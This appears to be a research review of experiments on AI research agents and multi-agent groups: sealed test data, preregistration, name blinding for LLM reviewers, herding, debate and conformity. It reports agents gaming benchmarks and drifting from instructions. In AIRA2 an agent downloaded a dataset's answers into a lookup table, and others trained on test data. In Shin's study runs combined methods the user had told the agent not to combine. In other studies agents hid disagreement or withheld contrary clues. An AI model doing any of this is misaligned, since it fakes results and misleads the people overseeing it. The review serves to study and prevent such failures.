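### Hidden labels and outside scoring

AIRA2, a system from Meta, runs up to eight agents in parallel to build machine-learning models. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. They measured its percentile rank, which is 100 if the system beats every other entrant and 0 if it comes last.

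Suppose a competition provides 10,000 records with correct labels. The system splits them at random, once, into three parts:

- The agents get 8,000 records with their labels and use them to train models.
- Another 1,000 guide the search. An agent submits a program, and a separate evaluator scores it on these records. The agent learns the score but never sees the labels.
- The last 1,000 are for the final choice. Neither the agents nor the search process can use them. When the search ends, the system picks the candidate that scores best on them.

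The chosen candidate is then scored on the competition's own test data. For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentile rank for each version.

| Length of search | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
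| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of figures show a large benefit relative to the standard errors of the individual averages, which are about four points. Without the protocol, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

#### Noise or overfitting

Earlier agents of this kind also stopped improving or got worse during long searches. Researchers blamed overfitting, in which a search finds candidates that fit quirks in the data used to score them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the main cause was noisy and inconsistent scoring.

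Suppose one candidate is one percentage point more accurate than another, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. If each candidate is scored on a different random sample, the worse one will win about 36% of the time. If both are scored on the same sample, the same records will tend to be hard for both, so much of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the worse candidate wins only 13% of the time. These mistakes matter more in a long search because the winner becomes the starting point for later candidates. Bugs can do even more damage. In some runs, faulty scoring code gave a candidate a perfect score, and no real improvement could beat it after that.

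To check for overfitting, the researchers also chose the final candidate by its score on the search records, the score the agents had been trying to improve throughout the run. Candidates chosen this way kept getting better on the competition's test data as the search went on, whereas overfitting to the search records should have made them worse. They did almost as well as the candidates chosen with the sealed records, so sealing a separate set for the final choice added little in these runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

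The protocol hid the labels, fixed the split, took scoring away from the agents and separated the final choice from the search. The comparison removed all of these together, so it can't show how much hiding the labels contributed. The evidence on noise suggests that the fixed split and outside scorer accounted for much of the effect, and neither hides anything by itself. But they may depend on hidden labels, since an agent that could read the labels could train on them and make its score meaningless. Testing a version with the same split and scorer but readable labels would show how much hiding them matters.

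The protocol's main drawback was that the agents couldn't train on 20% of the labelled data. The researchers didn't retrain the winning model on all the data at the end, which might have partly made up for this. Somebody also had to prepare the splits for each competition, although an agent could probably do this.

#### Answers available elsewhere

Hiding labels from an agent's working folder doesn't help if the agent can download them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read the code behind all 11 and found problems with five.

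In a task on financial questions, the agent downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and put them in a lookup table. It got a perfect score, compared with a previous best of 0.78. In a language task, it trained on data that included the test examples. In a programming task, it used a model that had probably seen the test problems in training. The other two cases were milder. In those, the agent picked models already trained on very similar tasks. The six clean results came mostly from tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules, where the agent had to train a model from scratch.

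All five problems were in language or programming tasks, for which public datasets and pretrained models are easy to find. An operator who seals data for such a task also has to control internet access and check which models the agent uses. These controls can't remove what the agent's language model retains from training, which may include winning Kaggle solutions, since many are public.

### Data sealed until the search ends

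Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used data that weren't on the agent's computer during the search. The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area into a single forecast. A simple average of the predictions is known to be hard to beat.

The agent could edit one script. A fixed program scored each version on forecasts from 2000 to 2016, and the system kept the new version if the score improved. A log recorded every attempt, including failures. Shin ran this search three times, for a total of 661 experiments. He assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after these searches, then scored each final script on them once.

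The table shows each method's typical forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a number below 1 means the method did better than the simple average. The last row shows the existing method that did best on the search data.

| Method | Search data, 2000–2016 | Sealed data, 2017–2025 | Sealed data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Agent, run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
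| Agent, run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Existing method | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

Run 2 seemed to cut the error almost in half during the search, but cut it by only 19% on the sealed data. Run 3 was 19% better than the simple average during the search but 9% worse on the sealed data. Anyone who had only the search scores would have wrongly preferred run 3 to run 1.

Part of the decline has causes other than the search. The two periods differ, most obviously because of the pandemic, and the existing method also lost most of its advantage, though no agent was involved. The sealed data cover only 36 quarters, too few to show that any of the methods beats the simple average (p = 0.18 for run 1 and 0.13 for run 2).

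Every run hid the later data from the agent, so the experiment can't show what the agent would have done with access to them. It still illustrates how testing on hidden data can expose a method that only looked good. The concealment may also have been incomplete, because the agent's language model could have learned about the economy after 2016 during training. Shin therefore calls the test a guardrail rather than proof.

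Sealed data also can't show whether an agent followed its instructions. Shin had asked for a better way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others. As progress slowed, the runs drifted from this request. Run 2, which did best on the sealed data, ended up with a different method that ranked the forecasters and corrected their biases. The log recorded this change, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

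### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Nobody can have seen a study's final results if the tool that will produce them doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* applies this idea to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of documents.

When a model labels documents for a study, a researcher can p-hack the results by trying one prompt after another. The proposed safeguard is to finalise the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, preregister them along with a list of eligible future models, and run the study on the first eligible model released. Withholding some of the documents until the prompt is final wouldn't solve the problem, because a prompt that biases the model's labels on one set of documents will probably bias them on the next set too.

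The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other was how often the second day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

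Most of the hacks failed on the next model, including 17 of 23 (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. In the researchers' own experiment, preregistered before the next eligible model came out, six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

These percentages are less impressive because the threshold for the diaries is low. A model that chose between the two days at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of tests. A hack that passed only by luck would therefore fail on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% in the experiment.

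A better comparison is the pass rate for all combinations, whether or not they had worked before. In the paper's full results for the diaries, 44 of 184 valid results (24%) reached the threshold. Combinations that had just worked on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, so choosing a prompt for its earlier success gave almost no advantage. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so earlier success helped somewhat. The protocol seems to remove much of the benefit of searching for a good prompt, but it can't fix a test that is too easy to pass. An ordinary one-sided test at the 0.05 level would have required 59%, and only two of the 184 diary results reached that.

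A researcher might also try to beat the protocol by registering the combination that had worked best so far, but in tests of strategies like this, at least 60% of the hacks still failed. Real effects survived better. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model.

The main drawback is the wait for a new model, although with four companies releasing models the median wait was only about ten days. The new model may also be unsuitable. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave no usable results for the diaries. Waiting without committing to a plan would offer little protection, since at least one combination produced a false result on four of the six models released after the preregistration.

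#### What the plan should contain

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a template for studies that use agents as experimental participants. Under it, researchers record the exact model version and settings, the full text of every prompt, and how they will treat refusals or malformed answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They write down in advance any rule for adjusting the study after a pilot, such as using harder questions if the agents get more than 90% right.

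A simulation in the paper shows why such details matter. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied the model, the prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as support for the finding.

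The paper argues that preregistration is needed more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else limits the search. This convincingly answers the objection that preregistering such experiments has little point. But the template still relies on researchers to say honestly that they haven't collected the data, and nobody has tested whether it makes conclusions more accurate. Running the experiment on the next model to be released would make that statement much easier to check, because anyone can look up the release date.

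### Replacing names with codes

An agent that can't see a result may still recall one from a familiar name. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) tested this by having Claude choose the 20 most promising drug targets from a list of 100 genes for each of four types of cancer, using measurements such as how often each gene is mutated. One prompt gave the genes' real names, and the other replaced them with codes such as "Gene_088". Both prompts included the same measurements, and each went to a fresh copy of the model. After the ranking, a table converted the codes back into names.

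On average, the two lists shared 84% of their genes, so hiding the names changed about three genes in 20. Famous genes tended to rank higher when Claude could see their names. In colorectal cancer, it ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first under its own name and fifth under a code. It justified ranking it first by mentioning existing drugs, which weren't in the data. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the less familiar gene DPP8 ranked third under a code and ninth under its name.

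The names mattered more when the data were less clear. In acute myeloid leukaemia, where a few genes stood out, 90% of the choices were the same, compared with 75% in glioblastoma, where many genes looked alike.

Both sets of lists included the same 11 approved drug targets. This is reassuring, but it is a very small test. The named lists already contained all the approved targets counted for these cancers, so hiding the names could not have improved the score. Nobody knows which of the genes that differed between the lists would make better targets, and Cuccarese says he is not claiming that hiding names gives better results. He claims that comparing the two lists shows how much the model relied on its memory.

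Some of the 16% may be ordinary variation, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt and Cuccarese ran each cancer prompt only once. He could have measured this variation by running the named prompt twice. A second experiment, on choosing undervalued shares from about 500 large American companies, used five runs. Hiding the companies' stock symbols changed an average of seven of the 20 choices (35%). Two companies ranked higher in four of the five runs when their symbols were visible, which suggests that the symbols had some consistent effect.

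Replacing names with codes can also remove useful information. KRAS is a proven drug target, and a drug company would want to know that. Some names are informative in themselves, such as chemical names that encode a molecule's structure. Cuccarese advises against codes for tasks meant to use the model's knowledge, such as reviewing the literature or suggesting hypotheses. The data can also reveal a coded name. For example, a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

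An operator who wants both kinds of information could have the agent rank the coded genes first, then show it the names and ask it to explain any changes it wants to make. Cuccarese didn't test this staged disclosure because he used separate copies for the two conditions.

### AI reviewers and authors' names

Human reviewers are more likely to accept a paper with a famous name on it. Researchers can test whether an AI reviewer is too by submitting the same paper to it thousands of times under different names.

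In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading science journal. They removed the real authors' names and either left the papers anonymous or added one of 40 invented names and one of four American universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities near them.

When the AI reviewer was shown an author's identity, it recommended rejection less often, by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. Its quality scores rose by only about 1%. It recommended rejection 0.5 points more often for papers from the less prestigious universities than for those from Harvard and Stanford. These figures suggest that even authors from the less prestigious universities did better than anonymous ones. Hiding identities may therefore make this model stricter with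 everyone as well as reduce the advantage of prestige.

The study collected 402,500 responses, which makes its averages precise, but they all come from one old model and ten papers. The papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers.

Other experiments suggest that prestige affects more than this one model. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) tested four models on named and anonymous versions of economics papers. GPT, Gemma and LLaMA rated papers higher when they carried a prominent economist's name, but Claude did not. All four rated papers from MIT and Harvard above the anonymous versions. Gemma also rated papers from three universities outside the US and UK below the anonymous versions.

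Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They compared versions of papers attributed to stronger and weaker universities but had no anonymous version, so they measured the effect of prestige rather than of hiding names. Most ratings didn't change. For papers the conference had rejected, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the stronger university's version higher in 26.9% of comparisons, the weaker one's higher in 7.6%, and the two equally in the rest. One review called the authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign".

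Whole-number ratings can hide a preference. The researchers also calculated an average rating from the probabilities that a model gave to each possible score. A model that is 60% sure of a 6 and 40% sure of a 7 would report a 6, but its average is 6.4. For papers the conference had accepted, Ministral 8B's final ratings favoured the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 1.5%. Its average ratings favoured the stronger university in 68.6% and the weaker one in 26.6%. Combining many AI reviews could turn such small preferences into different decisions.

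These models are all fairly old, but *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two more advanced models also favour prestigious institutions.

The researchers assigned the names themselves, so these experiments show that names influence AI reviewers, but not whether names are useful evidence in real submissions. None of the experiments measured whether anonymous reviews are more accurate.

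#### When removing the name isn't enough

A program can remove names from a paper before an AI reviewer reads it, which is easier to enforce than a rule that human reviewers must not look up the authors. But the AI reviewer may still recognise the work. GPT-4o-mini identified the real authors for six of the ten *PNAS* papers without internet access, even though the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. The training data probably included earlier drafts and press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to rewrite titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers.

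Writing style can also identify authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models can pick up signs of authorship in short scientific texts, even among experts in closely related fields, which human reviewers can't do reliably. Rewriting every submission to remove those signs might help, but it could also change a submission's meaning.

AI reviewers may also prefer papers written by AI. In the simulations in *LLM-REVal* (2025), they gave such papers significantly higher scores than papers written by people. The researchers then asked two people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest advantage. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of the 30 judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The sample is small and the pairs were chosen for their unusually large gaps, so this result can't show how often AI reviewers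 are wrong. But if an AI reviewer is responding to the way AI writes, hiding the authors' names won't remove the preference.

#### AI reviewers and results

Human reviewers find fewer errors in a paper when its result is positive. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI reviewers do the same by showing them versions of one paper with positive and null results. One reason to expect a similar bias is that language models learn from a literature in which positive results are heavily overrepresented. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that this training may leave AI reviewers poorly equipped to recognise flawed work, and proposes testing whether showing them examples of failed research helps.

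The closest evidence is about wrong results rather than null ones. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the text. More than 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the overall scores hardly fell. Deleting the numbers lowered the scores slightly less than changing them did, and by no more than the usual difference between two reviews of the same paper.

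Hiding a few results from these reviewers would therefore have changed their scores very little. It would have made the written reviews somewhat less useful, because reviewers can't quote wrong numbers they haven't seen. An AI-scientist system that uses only the score gains almost nothing from such quotes, and would do better to have a separate program recalculate the numbers.

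## Experiments on groups of AI agents that see one another's answers

Agents in a group can usually read one another's answers, and sometimes see how many of them agree. In the cascade model, seeing others' choices is enough to make later votes worthless. Real AI agents often exchange arguments, data or code as well as choices, so the model may not describe them well. Several experiments have compared groups whose members can see one another's work with groups whose members can't, and each kind of group did better in some of them.

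### Popularity counts

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people among eight separate groups, each with its own download counts starting from zero. A song's success varied a good deal from group to group, because songs with an early lead attracted more downloads, so success did not depend only on a song's appeal.

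In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. Each agent had a persona, including an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in one world never saw how many recommendations the songs had. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw each song's recommendation count so far, with the titles in random order. In another eight worlds of the same size, they saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

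The researchers measured how far the visible counts moved each world away from the choices of agents working alone. If p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in a world and q(i) is its share among the agents who saw no counts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i)).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. If there are only two songs and agents working alone like them equally, a world that splits 60–40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that splits 90–10 has a divergence of 0.37.

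Visible counts caused significant divergence in all 13 models. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the titles were in random order, and four times as large when they were in order of popularity. The worlds also diverged from one another, so the counts did more than exaggerate tastes that the agents already shared. When agents running Gemma 3 4B, a small model, saw the titles in order of popularity, the shares among the first 30 agents almost perfectly predicted the shares among the other 690 (correlation 0.998), while the choices of agents working alone hardly predicted them (0.118).

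In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads matched people's independent preferences better than earlier downloads did. The AI worlds showed no consistent improvement.

More capable models herded less. When lists were ordered by popularity, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Today's best models are stronger than any of the 13 tested, so they may herd less on a task this simple.

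The agents are only loosely comparable with people, who heard the songs and sampled as many as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to sample exactly four. Letting agents sample 12 songs reduced the divergence. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much stronger, because the model, songs and personas came from the same procedure. The experiment shows that a group choosing among 48 hypotheses could settle on one because a few early agents happened to like it. It can't show that the counts made the groups less reliable, because there is no correct answer to which song is best.

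### Better individual votes, worse group decisions

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) used a task with right answers, in which agents whose group has failed at a job try to work out which part of the system caused the failure. In one test, 12 agents ran a simulated trading firm in which the researchers had made one agent faulty. The other tests used a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a set of 121 real failures in smaller groups.

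Each agent wrote a report on its own behaviour and everyone else's, citing evidence from the log, and then voted in private. To test the effect of hiding reports, the experiment varied what agents saw before voting. In one condition, each agent saw only its own report until it had voted. In another, agents first read a summary of all the reports, and in a third they could also question one another. For the trading firm, the researchers reran only the voting, using the same saved sessions and reports, so differences in the sessions can't explain the results.

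The table shows how often the group identified the faulty agent in 102 trials with each model. The last column is for a single outside evaluator that read the whole log.

| Model | Own report only | After reading all reports | After reading and questioning | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 50% | 40% |

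The trading data contained a harmless oddity. A data feed reported company results from after the simulated date, and most agents mentioned this in their reports. An agent that hadn't read the other reports usually voted for whatever it considered most serious, which tended to be the real fault. After reading the other reports, many agents kept their vote for the real culprit but added a vote for the analyst who used the feed. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes changed by keeping the culprit and adding something innocent. The analyst then had at least as many votes as the culprit, and the group blamed the analyst. Unlike agents in the cascade model, these agents kept their own evidence and hedged by adding another suspect.

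Reading the reports made agents more likely to agree in all nine combinations of model and test. Unanimous votes rose from 0–39% of cases to 30–79%. Accuracy didn't change significantly outside the trading firm. In the test with real failures, GPT-OSS 120B's individual votes were exactly right 36% of the time, up from 20%, but the group's accuracy rose by only 1.7 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

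Votes can become much more accurate without helping the group, because wrong votes do little damage while they are scattered among different answers. Suppose five agents vote on the cause of each of ten failures. In every case, two agents name the faulty component and the other three each name a different wrong component. Only 40% of the votes are right, but the faulty component always gets the most votes, so the group is right every time. Now suppose the agents read one another's reports first, and all five name the faulty component in six cases and the same wrong component in the other four. Individual accuracy rises to 60%, but the group's accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

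Letting the agents question one another broke up the unanimity without restoring the original accuracy. In the clinic, questioning reduced accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points with all three models, because the agents came to suspect components that were not at fault. In the trading firm, the version with questioning used four to six times as much text as the version in which agents saw only their own reports.

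The large loss depended on an oddity in the data feed that happened to attract every agent's attention, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues have not repeated the test with a clean feed. The summary also listed the components that more than one agent had flagged, so it showed agents which answers were popular as well as the evidence. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### Debate between copies of a model

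In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. This also gives them more time to think, so a fair test has to give the comparison group the same amount. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate, in which three copies of a model read one another's responses in every round, with reflection, in which each copy revised its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. The study used three small models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

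They calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth from the correlation between the agents' correctness. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, while three reflecting agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10. These figures imply correlations of at least 0.9 with debate and between about 0.2 and 0.4 with reflection.

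A low number of independent voters doesn't prove that debate did harm, because three agents that pooled everything they knew and settled on the best answer would also be right or wrong on the same questions. The group's decision should be judged by its accuracy, which after three rounds of debate was 1.2 points higher than in the initial majority vote for two of the models. The third model's gain of 0.5 points could have been due to chance. However, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often under debate than under reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 points.

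Debate therefore improved the answer slightly but made agreement a worse guide to whether the answer was right. A selector that accepts any unanimous answer from three agents would accept more wrong ones after debate. Most of the agreement came from agents in the minority switching to the majority's answer. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. An operator can avoid some of this problem by recording the agents' answers before the debate, then using the debate to choose the final answer and the original split to judge how much independent support it had.

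Batra and colleagues also studied which parts of a peer's message lead an agent to change its answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, showing only a peer's final answer typically multiplied the odds of choosing that answer over the agent's own previous one by about 1.8. Showing the peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied the odds by about 3.7. The researchers also found signs that agents often don't check this reasoning carefully. They interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. Of the answers that changed during debate, 65% were already settled at that point, before the agent had written any reasoning of its own. Under reflection, the figure was 22%. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

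The reasoning an agent writes after reading a peer's argument often justifies a decision it has already made, so an operator can't treat that reasoning as a record of how the agent checked the peer's claim. The agent might still have weighed the argument while reading it.

### Removing the labels "self" and "peer"

A milder form of hiding leaves every answer visible but removes the labels that show which answer is the agent's own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate* with five models on four sets of questions. Five copies of a model debated, and each saw one peer's answer. When an agent and its peer disagreed, the researchers recorded how often the agent took the peer's answer ("conformity") and how often it kept its own ("obstinacy").

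Copies of one model are equally reliable on average, so the labels contain no information about who is right. Agents that ignored the labels should switch to a peer's answer about as often as they keep their own. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched on medical questions 80% of the time and kept its own answer 19% of the time. Without labels, it switched 51% of the time and kept its answer 49%. The labels made agents favor their peers' answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

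For the same model and questions, agents replaced a correct answer with a peer's wrong one 64% less often when the labels were removed. The drawback was that they also replaced a wrong answer with a peer's correct one 15% less often. In most of the other combinations, harmful changes also fell by a larger percentage than helpful ones.

These results are about individual revisions, and fewer bad revisions don't necessarily make the group's vote more accurate. For example, if five agents sit in a ring and each copies the answer of the agent on its left at the same time, every agent has conformed, but the group has the same five answers and the same majority as before. The main results don't include the accuracy of the final vote, which would show whether anonymous debate makes a group more reliable.

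The direction of the bias is also uncertain. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses but left the text unchanged, their agents favoured whichever response carried their own label. The swap typically multiplied the odds of favouring a response by two to four. Choi and colleagues found the opposite bias, with agents deferring to their peers. The disagreement could come from the teams' different models or from their different ways of measuring the bias. Removing the labels should reduce the bias in both cases.

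Labels are more useful when the agents differ in ability. In another of Batra and colleagues' tests, a peer described as having a strong record on similar questions influenced agents more than one described as a professor. If the record is real, hiding it deprives the agents of evidence about the peer's reliability.

### Sharing solutions with their scores

Agents that build things can share work that others can run and improve. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave the eight agents in AIRA2 a common pool containing every finished program and its score from the outside evaluator. When an agent becomes free, the system gives it an earlier program to improve or, 15% of the time, two programs to combine. The system is more likely to pick programs with higher scores. In a pool of ten, the best program would have a 45% chance of being picked as a starting point, and the fifth best 3.5%.

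A comparison version kept the hidden labels and the outside evaluator, but its eight agents worked in isolation and started every program from scratch. The table gives the average percentile rank in 30 past machine-learning competitions, along with the results for a single agent that could build on its own earlier programs.

| Length of search | Eight agents with a pool | Eight isolated agents | One agent building on its own work |
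|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 54.7 | 41.3 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 64.0 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 65.2 | 63.5 |

The isolated agents improved quickly and then almost stopped. After 72 hours they were only slightly ahead of a single agent with an eighth of their computing power, while the agents with a pool were still improving.

The gap of 10.8 points could overstate the benefit of sharing, because each isolated agent lost all memory of its own previous attempt whenever it submitted a program, in addition to losing access to the other agents' work. A fairer comparison would let eight agents each build on their own programs and choose the best result at the end. The researchers didn't test this version, but such a group would presumably do better than the single agent in the table.

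A further comparison gives some evidence that a shared pool helps. When the researchers gave the single agent as much total computing time as the eight agents, the eight still scored 7.5 points higher after 144 hours of processor time. The researchers suggest that exploring several directions at once keeps the search from getting stuck.

Copying is less dangerous here because the evaluator tests every copy. If an agent starts from a poor program because another agent liked it, the result will still get a poor score. In the song experiment, by contrast, each copied recommendation raised the count that later agents saw, and nothing outside the group could correct that count.

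### When each agent holds a different clue

Psychologists have long used hidden profile tasks to study groups that can solve a problem only by combining what their members know. In the tutoring example, every analyst might know that tutored pupils scored higher, while only one knows that the tutored pupils took an easier test and only another knows that the weakest pupils dropped out. Each analyst alone would probably believe that the tutoring worked, so a secret vote before they share what they know would repeat that mistake.

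#### Silence about disagreement

Discussion can correct a group's mistake only if some agent voices disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability c, and otherwise states its own. If it states the majority's answer, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer.

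Suppose that almost everyone starts out wrong. In each round, the small share of agents who privately hold the right answer is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The term ca is the loss from agents who stay silent and then come to accept what they said. The term (1 − c)γ is the gain from agents who speak up. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that c must be below

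c* = γ / (γ + a).

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate of hiding disagreement is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% a round when agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round when they hide it 70% of the time, and the group then stays with the wrong answer. The threshold exists only if agents see at least three others, because with one visible peer a single correct statement is already the majority.

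The researchers estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for a private answer as well as a public one. Comparing the two shows whether an agent answers differently when nobody else will see, though the private answer may not reveal what the model "believes". The more a group's silence exceeded its critical value, the less the group gained from discussion. This held in the researchers' own task and in two of three others. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced their silence, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

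A follow-up experiment with four models controlled the silence directly. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to do so increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other models already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

Models that reason before answering also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. Groups of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often shared enough clues to settle the question, and they gained more from discussion.

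In this study the agents themselves hid information by suppressing their disagreement. This is particularly harmful because each agent that does so adds a vote to the majority that the others see. When a system keeps all first answers secret, dissenters have no visible majority to conform to. The results are therefore a good reason to make agents share their clues, but they are weak evidence against collecting private votes first.

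#### Seeing more of the group

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, varied how many peers each agent could hear. Each peer has a score, s, that depends on its connection to the reader and its prominence in the network. The share of the reader's attention that it gets is

s^(1/β) / Σ s^(1/β),

where the sum covers all the peers the reader is connected to and β sets how widely attention spreads. The system then shows the reader the smallest set of peers that together account for 90% of its attention. Suppose three peers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 0.1, the first gets over 99% of the attention, so the reader sees only that peer. With β at 3, the shares are 39%, 33% and 29%, and the reader sees all three.

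In one test, 24 copies of a small model each held a different clue to a problem, and a confident agent with the wrong answer was placed in the most prominent position. With narrow attention, the group followed this agent and was right about 10% of the time. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. A game in which villagers must identify a hidden enemy gave a similar result.

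In the narrow setting, agents could see the worst member but not most of the group, so this case unusually favours seeing more peers. Groups with narrow attention didn't collapse when the misleading leader was absent. Automatically reducing the prominence of any agent that was getting too much attention also helped groups recover. In the clue task, this raised accuracy from 10% to 61% over the course of the discussion. The problem was unequal visibility, and hiding the leader from more of the group worked nearly as well as showing everyone more peers.

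### Evidence, opinions and repetition

These results may conflict because sharing helps when agents exchange evidence they can check or facts that others lack, but does harm when they exchange bare opinions or popularity counts. The table compares the studies on this point.

| Study | What agents could see | Did it add relevant facts? | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Recommendation counts | No | Moved away from independent choices; no correct answer |
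| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Reports with evidence, and a list of common suspects | Some, but many reports repeated one irrelevant oddity | Much less accurate in one of three tests |
| Batra and colleagues | Answers and reasoning from copies of the same model | Few, if any | Slightly more accurate at best, with more unanimous errors |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Programs and outside scores | Yes | Better, though isolation also removed memory |
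| Mansuri and colleagues | Answers and individual clues | Yes, when agents disclosed them | Gained less when agents hid disagreement |
| Liu and colleagues | Messages from peers with different clues | Yes | Much more accurate when a prominent agent was wrong |

The explanation fits the song counts, the pool of programs and both studies with divided clues. The trading firm is harder to explain, because its agents shared evidence as well as opinions. They cited the log in their reports, and the oddity in the data feed was real. Any agent with access to the feed could have confirmed it, but the group would still have blamed the wrong analyst, because the oddity had nothing to do with the failure.

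A checkable fact therefore helps only if it bears on the question and the reader hasn't already counted it. When several agents report the same oddity, the later reports add almost no information but make the oddity look more important. A score on sealed data doesn't have this problem, since it measures what the group is trying to achieve. The debate results also fit this narrower explanation. Three copies of one model answering the same question have the same information, so they can correct one another's slips but can add few new facts.

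This explanation is more convincing than a simple contrast between evidence and opinion, but it was revised after the results were known. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and group sizes, any of which might explain the pattern. Batra and colleagues separated answers from reasoning within one task, but they measured how much each swayed an agent, not whether it made the group more accurate.

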